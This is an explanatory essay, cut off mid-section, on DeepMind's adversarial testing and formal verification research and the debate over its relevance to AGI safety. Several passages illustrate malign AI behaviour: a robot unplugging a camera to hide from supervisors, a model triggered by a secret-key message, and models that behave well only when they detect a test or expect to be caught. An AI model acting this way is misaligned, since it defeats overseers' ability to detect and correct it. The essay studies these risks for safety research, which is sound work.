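# The debate over whether DeepMind's adversarial robustness and verification work matters for AGI safety

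## What did DeepMind's robustness and verification team propose?

From about 2017, a team led by Pushmeet Kohli at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, studied failures in neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data. These networks can score very well on ordinary tests but go badly wrong on rare or deliberately chosen inputs. The team searched for such inputs, trained networks to withstand them and tried to prove mathematically that none were left. People concerned with the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, disagreed about how much this would help. Some thought that alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users want, would need such worst-case guarantees. Others doubted that the proofs would ever work for large systems or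 that anyone could write down the right thing to prove, and some expected industry to do the work anyway.

The team set out its programme in a March 2019 blog post, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues' *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. The post credits the "Robust and Verified Deep Learning group" and lists its members as Kohli, Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. The team's name varied. A talk abstract from Los Alamos National Laboratory uses "Robust and Verified AI team", and a London School of Economics speaker page, *Pushmeet Kohli*, uses both "Secure Machine Learning" and "Robust Machine Learning". Kohli used both "safe and robust AI team" and "machine learning safety team" in one interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019).

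DeepMind also had a separate technical AGI safety team. Kohli told Wiblin that the two were "sister teams" that shared techniques. Kohli's team worked on problems that machine learning already had, while the AGI safety team worked on problems that Kohli expected more powerful systems to raise in a few years. Kohli thought the underlying problems were much the same and saw reliability as part of building any capable system. In a later talk, Qin described the purpose of Kohli's team as making sure that every algorithm DeepMind deployed went through specification checks. Qin called the long-term view equally important, but added, "Thinking much longer term, my imagination fails me."

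### Bugs, specifications and the worst case

Programmers call any behaviour that departs from a program's intended function a bug, and Kohli and colleagues applied the word to machine learning. Identifying a bug in this sense requires a specification, a precise statement of how a system's outputs must relate to its inputs. For example, a specification might require that an image's label stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a given amount, or that a model's predictions about a moving object obey the laws of physics.

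Machine learning researchers usually train a system on one set of data and test it on another. This measures average-case performance, or how well the system does over typical inputs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the input it handles worst, which is hard to infer from a good average. Researchers usually demonstrate this with an adversarial example, an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong. The post's example is a photograph of a three-toed sloth, which a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After carefully calculated noise is added, no more than 0.0078 in any pixel and invisible to a viewer, the classifier labels the picture a race car with the same confidence.

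### Adversarial testing

The simplest way to look for failures is to run a system in random situations and count how often it fails, but this works poorly when failures are rare. A driving agent that crashes once in 100,000 trips will complete 10,000 random test trips without a crash about nine times in ten, and the tester will have learned almost nothing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues studied this problem for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. They found that random testing could miss an agent's failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computation as training had.

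The team trained a second model, an "adversarial value function", on records of past runs to predict which situations were most likely to make the agent fail, then focused testing on those situations. Because a good agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, the second model learned from related but less robust agents. Kohli and colleagues reported that, in simulated driving and the control of a simulated humanoid body, this method found failures within minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed. The speed-up depends on weak and strong agents failing in similar situations, so the method could still miss a failure peculiar to the strong agent.

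Ruderman, Everett and colleagues found more striking failures with a different search. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* tested agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view and perform as well as people on average. Instead of adding calculated noise, the researchers searched for the maze layouts where the agents did worst. This kind of search needs no access to the agent's internals, since it can try some layouts, keep the one with the lowest score, alter it and try again. It found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes, and the agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls. The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with quite different architectures, which suggests a gap in what the agents learned from the training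 mazes rather than a quirk of one network.

### Robust training and interval bounds

Once a tester can find bad inputs, the natural next step is to train on them. Adversarial training does so continually, and its objective has a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. The perturbation $\delta$ may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause on each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to make the average of these losses over the training data as small as possible.

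Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice the inner step uses the worst one that a search finds, which can be far from the true worst. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a handwritten eight for which a standard attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to change the network's answer. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network read the eight as a two.

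Gowal and colleagues therefore replaced the search with a guaranteed upper limit on the loss. Their method, interval bound propagation, starts from a box of images in which each pixel may lie anywhere within $\epsilon$ of its original value. It works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$. If the incoming box has centre $m$ and half-width $r$, the outgoing box has centre $Wm + b$ and half-width $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry made positive. An activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the new interval. The network outputs a score for each label. If the lowest possible score of the right label is above the highest possible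 score of every other label, no perturbation in the box can change the answer.

A network with two inputs is small enough to do by hand. Let $x_1$ lie in [0.9, 1.1] and $x_2$ in [0.4, 0.6], and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),\quad y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.3$$

The specification is that $y$ is positive. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 to 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ also ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Neither goes below zero, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. The lower limit on $y$ comes from combining the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which gives 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the upper limit is 0.7. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that $y$ is positive.

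But $y$ is always positive. When $y$ is written out, $x_1$ cancels, leaving $y = 1.3 - 2x_2$, which ranges only from 0.1 to 0.5. The interval method misses this because it keeps a separate range for each unit and discards the link between them. Its lower limit combines an $h_1$ that requires $x_1 = 0.9$ with an $h_2$ that requires $x_1 = 1.1$. If 0.5 replaces 0.3, the limits become [0.1, 0.9] and the proof succeeds. Computer scientists call such a method sound but incomplete. Whatever it proves is true, but it cannot prove every true statement, so a failed proof is not evidence of a bug.

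Gowal and colleagues found that a network adapts when trained with these limits, even though they seem too loose to train on. Earlier researchers had mostly turned to tighter limits that take more computation. Gowal and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a loss computed from the worst-case scores, in which the right label gets its lowest possible score and the others their highest. Training began with the ordinary loss alone and $\epsilon$ at zero, then gradually brought in the second loss and increased $\epsilon$. By the end, the limits were nearly exact. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, interval bounds alone guaranteed an error rate of at most 8.21%, and a solver that needed far more computation could only improve that to 8.05%.

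The method was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a competing method with guarantees.

The table below shows the main results of 2018. "Verified error" is the share of test images for which the verifier could not rule out a wrong answer, so no attacker within the limit can cause a higher error rate. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and the team shrank its images to 64 × 64 pixels. The last column gives the earlier results that Gowal and colleagues set out to beat.

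| Data and $\epsilon$ | Ordinary network, clean images | Ordinary network, under attack | Interval-trained network, clean images | Interval-trained network, verified error | Earlier verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.65% | 27.72% | 1.06% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 99.63% | 1.66% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 100% | 50.51% | 67.96% | 78.22% |
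| ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.84% | 100% | 84.04% | 93.87% | none |

The result for handwritten digits is impressive, but the results for photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers about a third of the images, and the network gets half of the unaltered images wrong, three times the ordinary rate. The ImageNet figure matters mainly because nobody had proved anything of the kind at that scale before (a network that always gave the same answer would have a verified error of 99.9%). On CIFAR-10 with the smaller limit of 2/255, interval training did worse than an earlier method, with a verified error of 49.98% compared with 46.11%.

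### Formal verification by duality

Interval training makes a network easy to verify. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) wanted a verifier that would work regardless of how a network was trained. They treated verification as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the largest amount by which the output violates the specification across all permitted inputs. If this maximum is below zero, the specification holds.

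Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method can become impractically long as the network grows. But any upper limit on the violation is enough for a proof, provided it is below zero. To get one, Dvijotham and colleagues relaxed the equations that tie each layer to the one before. Each unit may take any value within its interval, and a new term in the objective multiplies any disagreement with the previous layer by a number called a multiplier. In real runs of the network there is no disagreement and this term is zero, so the maximum of the relaxed problem can never fall below the true one. The relaxed problem also splits into small pieces that a computer can solve one unit at a time. The method then adjusts the multipliers to make the limit as low as possible, and the limit is valid even if the adjustment stops early.

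The two-input network shows what the multipliers buy. With the original constant of 0.3, a violation means that $-y$, or $h_2 - h_1 - 0.3$, reaches zero or more. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ range freely over [0.3, 0.7] and add the two prices:

$$h_2 - h_1 - 0.3 + \lambda_1\big(h_1 - (x_1 - x_2)\big) + \lambda_2\big(h_2 - (x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big)$$

With both multipliers at zero, the maximum is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1, the same result as in the failed interval proof. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = -1$, the terms in $h_1$, $h_2$ and $x_1$ cancel, leaving $2x_2 - 1.3$. This is never more than −0.1, so $y$ is at least 0.1 and the proof succeeds. The bound is exact here because both ReLUs are active for every permitted input. When a ReLU is active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others, a gap can remain between the bound and the true value, so the dual method is also sound but incomplete.

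In the 2018 experiments, with 300 seconds for each combination of image and wrong label, the verifier's limits nearly matched the results of the best attacks for small perturbations, up to about two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Dvijotham and colleagues also obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial guarantees for a CIFAR-10 network, though they admitted that the network was "rather poor". Some of their specifications covered more than keeping one label fixed. One network used a software project's activity to predict whether it would pass 40 commits (saved changes to its code) within 250 days, and the verifier calculated a limit on how often small changes in the data could make that prediction flip over time. Another test calculated a limit on how far an attacker could push the predicted sum of two handwritten digits from its true value.

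### What the team left open in 2019

Kohli and colleagues ended their post with four directions for further work. Testing and verification methods would have to keep up with larger and more complex models, and the post suggests using AI to help design them. Engineers needed public, partly standardised tools. Research on adversarial examples had mostly dealt with small perturbations of images and needed to move to properties that matter in the world. Qin's later talk gives an example: the team trained a classifier that tells smiling faces from unsmiling ones against changes of skin tone instead of pixel noise, and the gap in accuracy between two skin-tone groups fell from 33% to 3.8%.

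The last direction was learning specifications. All the methods above start from a specification that someone has already written, but correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, especially for agents that act in unstructured surroundings. Kohli and colleagues hoped for systems that could start with the partial specification people can give and learn more of it from feedback on the systems' behaviour.

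## Is making AI reliable the same problem as making AGI safe?

Kohli's team wanted guarantees because good average scores can hide failures in systems that people already use. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wanted them for future systems. In February 2018 he argued that a powerful AI system might do irreversible damage soon after it went wrong, so developers would need to know that even rare failures, and failures in unfamiliar situations, would never be too bad. He thought this might be too hard, and considered it one of the most likely reasons that alignment might be impossible for systems built with existing machine learning methods.

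Christiano mainly wanted to rule out malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful, rather than benign failures, which are ordinary mistakes. Much of the hope that guarantees were achievable rested on this target being narrower than preventing every mistake. A warehouse robot fails benignly if it drops a crate because it has never encountered an icy floor, and malignly if it unplugs the camera so that its supervisors can't see what it does next. By this definition, the sloth labelled as a race car and the agents lost in simple mazes were benign failures.

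The two problems can overlap. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible plans for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will favour plans that exploit the error, and the system will work capably against the person's interests. Christiano hoped to avoid this by training systems to be corrigible, meaning that they help people stay in control of them and correct them, instead of training them to find the best possible plan. He called this hope highly speculative.

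The proposal also needs an overseer, the person or system that judges whether a model's behaviour is acceptable. Christiano wanted the overseer to be much smarter than the model, and hoped to get one through amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant. Such an overseer might be able to recognise a catastrophe from an input and the model's output. The goal is then to find a model that never gives an output the overseer would call catastrophic. Christiano suspected that safety researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

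### What a search can miss

Christiano saw three complementary routes to this goal: adversarial training, formal verification and transparency (understanding what goes on inside a model). Kohli's team was already working on the first two.

Random testing easily misses rare failures, as with the driving agent, and the problem gets worse as more people use a system. A model that fails catastrophically in one use out of a million has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 random tests, but if people then use it 100 million times, they should expect about 100 catastrophic failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. For one in 100 million, the tester needs about 300 million, three times the number of uses in this example. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, which is not true when the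 system meets an unfamiliar situation.

An adversary that searches for failures finds more than random testing does, but it also has limits. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 16th failure would then turn up 18 hours into the search and the 24th after about six months. A thousand times as much computing power would add only about ten more. Once deployed, the system will meet situations that the adversary never tried, because the world is far more complex than any training process. If years of use amount to a million times as much searching as the developer did, they would expose about 20 more failures.

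Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's job easier. Kohli's team did this in a small way in its driving tests, using weaker agents to learn where a strong one was likely to crash. Christiano also worried that adversarial training might take too long or never settle on a good model, but he thought these problems were less likely to make the approach fail.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, was more doubtful. Adversarial training has to find every way an agent could fail catastrophically, since the agent needs to stumble on only one. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information could plausibly find them all, but that it would be very hard to know it had. A search that finds nothing looks the same whether there is nothing to find or the search is too weak. For example, the handwritten eight survived a standard attack but fell to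 an exhaustive search, which is possible only for small problems. Shah still wanted the research to go ahead because it would remove some failures, but he doubted it could ever support a strong argument that none remained.

By then Christiano had revised the proposal in "Worst-case guarantees". The new version lets the adversary offer a "pseudo-input", a description that narrows down the possible inputs, instead of a complete input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a message signed with a secret key. An adversary without the key can't write that message, but it can describe one, and the overseer can ask what the model would do if it received one.

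This makes it possible to find some failures that no ordinary search could reach. But someone has to work out how the model would respond to an input that nobody can construct, and the adversary still has to think of the right description. The revision makes a complete search more plausible, but it doesn't give developers a way to know that a search was complete, which was Shah's main point.

### Looking inside the model

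Working out a model's response without running it requires some understanding of its internals. Christiano gave an example of why behaviour alone may mislead. Aliens run human evolution to produce mathematicians, then take some people away to work on alien problems. Over several generations, the aliens remove everyone who doesn't cooperate. The people who remain solve every problem faithfully, so the aliens conclude that they always will. If the aliens could read minds, they might learn that these people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

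Christiano thought that malign failures should be easier to detect in this way than benign ones. He argued that a model gets its intelligence only from gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training data. A part of the network that never does anything during training therefore can't be intelligent. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use parts of the network that are active in training but behave badly under other conditions. In some sense the model must be checking for those conditions all along, so an investigator could study what it does on its actual training data instead of trying to imagine every possible input.

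Shah at first thought this assumed that the model would not generalise well beyond its training data. Christiano replied that it required only that the intelligent parts do something during training, and Shah accepted the clarification. Shah's broader reservation still applied, which was that transparency would make a system safer but probably nobody could guarantee that it would reveal every failure in a form that people understand.

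Christiano later set a stricter standard in *My research methodology*, where "worst case" means the least convenient facts about how neural networks learn and generalise, rather than the worst input. A training method passes only if nobody can tell a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. The 2018 argument about transparency might not pass, because it depends on a particular view of where a trained model's intelligence comes from.

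If transparency reveals a potentially catastrophic failure, the obvious response is to create examples of it and train the model on them. Christiano warned that many rounds of this might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. A developer with any doubts about its methods should treat finding even one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

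This differs from how Kohli's team handled bugs, which was normally to find a failure and train it away. That approach makes sense for an image classifier, because its remaining mistakes don't depend on whether anyone is looking for them. But if a model behaves well only when it predicts that bad behavior would be caught, training away the visible failures could also destroy the evidence of the problem.

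### Kohli's case from software engineering

Kohli thought the similarities mattered more than the differences. In the June 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he treated "value alignment" and "specification consistency" as long-term and near-term versions of much the same problem. He described machine learning as a translation service. People bring a partial description of what they want, often just a set of examples, and receive a system that is supposed to behave accordingly. On this view, everyone in the field has to ask whether the translation is faithful, and safety work has no clear boundary.

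Kohli also rejected the idea that safety is a tax on progress, comparing safety to a seatbelt. A seatbelt makes little difference on a one-kilometre drive, but of two people who set out to drive around the world, the one wearing a seatbelt is more likely to finish. The comparison works well for failures that stop a project early, which companies have a strong reason to prevent because customers won't keep paying for a product that fails. The comparison is less reassuring for a system that works profitably for years and then does serious harm.

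Kohli cited Microsoft Windows as a precedent. It used to crash so often that its error screen became known as the Blue Screen of Death, and he credited two or three decades of work on software testing and formal verification with making such crashes rare. Wiblin asked whether machine learning might be worse, since Windows at least stopped when it failed, while a learned system might keep doing things nobody intended. Kohli saw no basic difference, because ordinary programs can also fail to stop, and it is very hard to prove that a program will ever finish.

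That is a fair answer about stopping, but the history of Windows also depended on people being able to recover from crashes. They restarted their computers, and Microsoft had decades to learn from the failures. Christiano was concerned about a failure that leaves no second attempt. The Windows precedent therefore supports Kohli's choice of methods better than it supports expecting engineers to fix problems as they go.

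Shah replied that month in issue 57 of the Alignment Newsletter, which had covered the team's March 2019 post in issue 52. Shah liked the comparison with programming but saw a difference in kind. A faulty traffic light can kill people, but engineers can probably write its safety constraints in a formal language (for instance, that crossing streams of traffic never get a green light together). With AGI, mistakes may do extreme harm and nobody can write the specification. Shah acknowledged that Kohli had named learning specifications as a key research area. Shah still expected Kohli to deny the difference in kind, but was not sure why Kohli would.

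They agreed on more than this suggests. Kohli had told Wiblin that a system built for one domain needs only a limited language for stating what it should do, whereas an AGI could in principle solve any problem. "So then what is the language in which you specify it?" Kohli asked. People might have to build a translator between the system's concepts and their own, or build the system so that it shares human abstractions. Kohli, too, regarded this as a challenge unique to AGI. They still disagreed about how confident the record of ordinary software should make anyone that it can be solved.

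In the discussion below the newsletter, a reader asked Shah what the programming analogy had taught. Shah gave an example from program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to fit a specification. A student who wants a program that sorts lists might require every item in the output to be smaller than the items after it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and so does one that ignores its input and counts up from zero. The student forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

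One more line fixes that mistake, because everyone knows exactly what sorting is. Nobody has an equally clear idea of how an AGI should behave to check a draft against. Shah admitted that the analogy had not helped much in finding solutions. A reader asked whether the idea of learning specifications from feedback had been worked out in more detail than in the team's post, and Shah knew of nothing further. In mid-2019, learning specifications was the least developed part of the programme, though it mattered most to this disagreement.

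### Changing the direction or only the date

Wiblin put Kohli's views to Christiano that August, in Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019). Christiano, who had only skimmed the Kohli transcript, agreed with a good deal of it. He thought that making AI systems do what people want is closely tied to making them capable, and that people would more likely than not find a good solution. But he sounded less optimistic than Kohli. In the podcast's own transcript, he gives a 10% chance that people will fail and "lose the majority of the value of the future". In a cleaned-up transcript by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, the figure is "tens of percent" (*Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, 2019).

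Christiano's main disagreement was about what counts as progress on alignment. If all AI research sped up equally, dangerous capabilities and safety techniques would both arrive sooner, and people would face the same risks with the same preparation. By this reasoning, the average piece of AI research has almost no effect on the long-term outcome. To change that outcome, a researcher has to advance safety relative to everything else. A commenter on Shah's newsletter had complained that DeepMind's leaders seemed unfamiliar with or unconvinced by a similar idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "differential technological development", which favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

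Christiano also distinguished two problems that Kohli's emphasis on communication tends to merge. A system that misunderstands its users is a poor product, so companies will work on that problem anyway. Christiano worried more about a system that understands very well what people want and how they would react, but isn't trying to help them. Better communication would not fix such a system, and a better model of its users might even help it appear cooperative. Christiano therefore argued that people concerned about the long term should be "fussy" and favor problems that companies don't need to solve to make money.

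Yet when Wiblin asked about the DeepMind team's techniques, Christiano was "pretty psyched about adversarial testing and training and verification". Ordinary training checks a system only on situations that have already come up, so it can't rule out a catastrophe in a new one. Christiano wanted training to include information about what would count as catastrophic. Researchers would benefit from getting good at these methods, applying them to richer specifications and learning where they fail.

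This enthusiasm seems to conflict with the advice to be selective, since a company selling driverless cars badly needs robust systems. I think the two are compatible, because the methods don't depend on why a model fails.

An adversary that looks for outputs the overseer would call catastrophic can catch a confused model or a hostile one. The 2019 programme allowed for this use, since DeepMind's post lists "safety constraints to avoid catastrophic failures" among the properties a system might have to satisfy. But the team's published experiments mostly concerned confused models, so Christiano's praise applies more to the methods, and the skills people gain by using them, than to the results.

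Christiano was also praising the work as a partial solution. In the same answer he named interpretability (also called transparency) as the third main approach, and the alien example shows why it matters. A model that understands its overseers may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Searching harder for bad behaviour helps only if the search can produce situations that the model can't distinguish from real ones, or if someone can see what the model is checking for.

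An extra researcher on such a team might change the direction of AI or only how soon it arrives, depending on how much of the work would happen without them. Christiano did not estimate that. The work could also bring dangers closer by making products usable sooner. Christiano thought this harm was small, because a general speed-up made little difference to the long-term outcome, and would even have welcomed a machine learning field twice as large if half its members cared about the long term. John Maxwell, commenting on the cleaned-up transcript, also saw value in having safety-minded people at the cutting edge, reasoning that much of safety may lie in practical details. Maxwell pointed out that cryptographers rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers without any proof that it is difficult. Bensinger disagreed with Christiano about speed and would have considered a general speed-up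 bad news. On that view, robustness research that also speeds up deployment has to improve safety enough to outweigh the harm of having less time.

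## Could formal verification guarantee that a large model is safe?

Christiano wanted researchers to work on verification as well as testing. A proof rules out failures, whereas a search that finds none may just have been too weak, which was Shah's complaint. Two obstacles separate the proofs of 2018 from a proof that a large model is safe. The calculation may be infeasible at that size, and even if faster computers made it feasible, researchers may not be able to write down the property to prove.

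### Why size makes proofs hard

Given enough time, an exact verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks because a network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of such networks used in an annual competition for verification tools. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, starts with a formula made of true-or-false variables and builds a network with one input for each variable. Half of the network computes whether the formula is true, and the other half rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that could quickly tell whether the network ever outputs "true" could therefore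 quickly solve a family of logic problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

If each of $n$ ReLUs can be active or inactive, there are up to $2^n$ combinations to check. Thirty units give about a billion, and the 300 in a small network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Real verifiers avoid most of this work by splitting the problem one unit at a time and using bounds that are quick to compute to settle large groups of cases together. This has helped a great deal. Checks on the aircraft networks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

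The shortcut works only if the bounds are tight, and interval bounds loosen with depth. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer outputs their sum and their difference. Both outputs lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the true result is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds don't account for the link between the outputs and give −4 to 4. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use this example for a single step. If the same pair of layers repeats, with no ReLUs, each repetition doubles the true range and quadruples the calculated one. After 20 layers, the calculated range is 1,024 times too wide.

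Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the same effect in networks that classify handwritten digits when they replaced a tighter method with intervals for some intermediate steps. The lower limits were off by less than a ten-millionth in the shallowest network, by 5.6 in one twice as deep and by 792 in one three times as deep. The tighter method tracks how each unit depends on the original inputs, so it can account for terms that cancel. It also needs far more memory. A test network with a single, very wide hidden layer took almost 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor.

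Christiano thought the size problem might be manageable. Developers can train a model to be easy to verify, as Gowal and colleagues did, and they might need to prove only an "easy" property that the model satisfies with room to spare. Kohli also thought neural networks had an advantage over ordinary software, because a network repeats a few simple operations while a program mixes many different kinds.

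### What verifiers could prove by 2026

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions on the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many of the questions were about whether small changes to an image could change its label. Others were about whether a controller would keep a simulated vehicle stable, or whether predictions about a power grid would stay within physical limits.

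The 94% success rate overstates the field's progress. Nearly a third of the questions concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and only 18 concerned the network with 138 million. That network had also been the largest a year earlier, in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One test set used vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same architecture as language models. Its designers limited them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify.

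Progress on provably robust image classifiers has been uneven. Konstantin Kaulen trained several with current methods for the 2026 competition. One was provably robust to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on 35.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, and it classified 57% of unaltered images correctly. Gowal and colleagues reached 32% and 49% in 2018. For changes of up to 2/255, the provably robust share rose more, from 54% for the best method in 2018 to 66%.

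AI may help people build verification tools faster. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and the tool settled 3,108 of the main questions. But it combines known kinds of bounds with the same strategy of splitting cases, so its success doesn't show that the exponential growth has gone away.

For language models the guarantees are much narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents certificates for two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Many of the certificates concern attention heads, the components that determine which words the model draws on as it processes a text. A typical certificate guarantees that a head will keep giving most weight to the same word if the numbers representing the input shift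 slightly. By the researchers' calibration, shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% as large as the smallest shift caused by swapping one token (a word or part of a word) for another, so the certificates don't cover even a one-word change to the prompt.

The results that span several layers are weaker evidence than a fully proven bound, because they also depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. The method is still useful for checking claims about a model's internals. For example, earlier researchers had assigned two attention heads in GPT-2 the same role, spotting repeated words. Under very small shifts, one head kept its focus in all 60 test sentences, while the other did so in only one.

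Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, worked with full-sized models but asked instead how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to one particular prompt. A language model chooses each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so the possible replies form a branching tree. Nazeri and colleagues steered a search towards harmful branches and added up the probabilities of the harmful replies it found. The true probability of a harmful reply can't be lower than this total.

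This method can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. An upper limit on the chance of a harmful reply still has to come from random sampling. A thousand harmless replies to one prompt would show, with 99% confidence, only that the chance of a harmful reply to that prompt is below about 0.5%. The method also needs a judge, such as another neural network, to decide which replies are harmful, so the result is only as reliable as that judge.

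### What would the proof say?

Kohli thought specification was the harder problem. "You can only verify what you can specify," he told Wiblin and Harris. He imagined telling someone that a car has four wheels and can drive itself, and that person mistaking a child's four-wheeled scooter for a car. Two people can easily correct this mistake because they share many other concepts, but nobody can assume that a machine shares those concepts.

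One of the competition's test sets applies formal specification to ordinary language, using the examples of chatbots that should admit to being machines when asked and medical chatbots that might give harmful advice. Its designers took sentences that a classifier should recognise, generated paraphrases and used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. They then drew a box around the numbers for each group of paraphrases. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers infinitely many points, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

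In issue 24 of his Alignment Newsletter, Shah noted that if human judges decide what counts as correct, nobody can put those judges into the specification. In issue 152, he summarised an essay by Quinn Dougherty on careers in formal verification, which distinguished three possibilities: people can write a specification of safe AI that a computer can use, they can write only a mathematical or philosophical one with no computable version, or they can never write one at all. Formal verification applies only to the first case, and Dougherty found nobody who expected that case to hold, even at a Berkeley research centre whose mission is to build provably beneficial AI. Dougherty was therefore fairly pessimistic about verification as a way to reduce existential risk.

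A reader who worked on testing tools replied that writing safety properties in code is worthwhile even without proofs, because it clarifies what people want and lets a computer search for violations. Another commenter doubted that anyone would find properties clean enough to write in code, but was enthusiastic about testing against learned models of such properties, which developers would treat as good but imperfect. Testing is a reasonable use for an imperfect specification, but a proof would be riskier because it would show that a system satisfies the learned model, including its mistakes.

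Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought alignment researchers were giving up too easily. In 2021 he said they were making a terrible mistake by rejecting safety practices from other engineering fields. In 2022 he urged people to "actually write a damn specification", which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for different uses.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, later replied that this misunderstands what an AGI would be for. His former colleagues could specify a sensor because they knew what it had to measure, how often and how accurately. But someone might ask an AGI to build a company the way Jeff Bezos built Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet.

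Byrnes argued that a specification can't just list what an AGI must not do, because a capable system held to the letter of the list would find loopholes. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the list, they could replace the list with "Don't do bad things." This is a strong argument against hoping that a longer specification will solve the problem, though a detailed list could still help people test a system for particular failures. Byrnes also agreed with much of Achiam's case. He regarded deep understanding and extensive testing as the bare minimum for a technology that has to work the first time, and guessed that a useful specification would describe an AGI's motivation instead of its actions.

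### Christiano's ways round the problem

In 2018 Christiano had offered three ways to verify a model without a handwritten specification. He didn't think any of them was enough alone.

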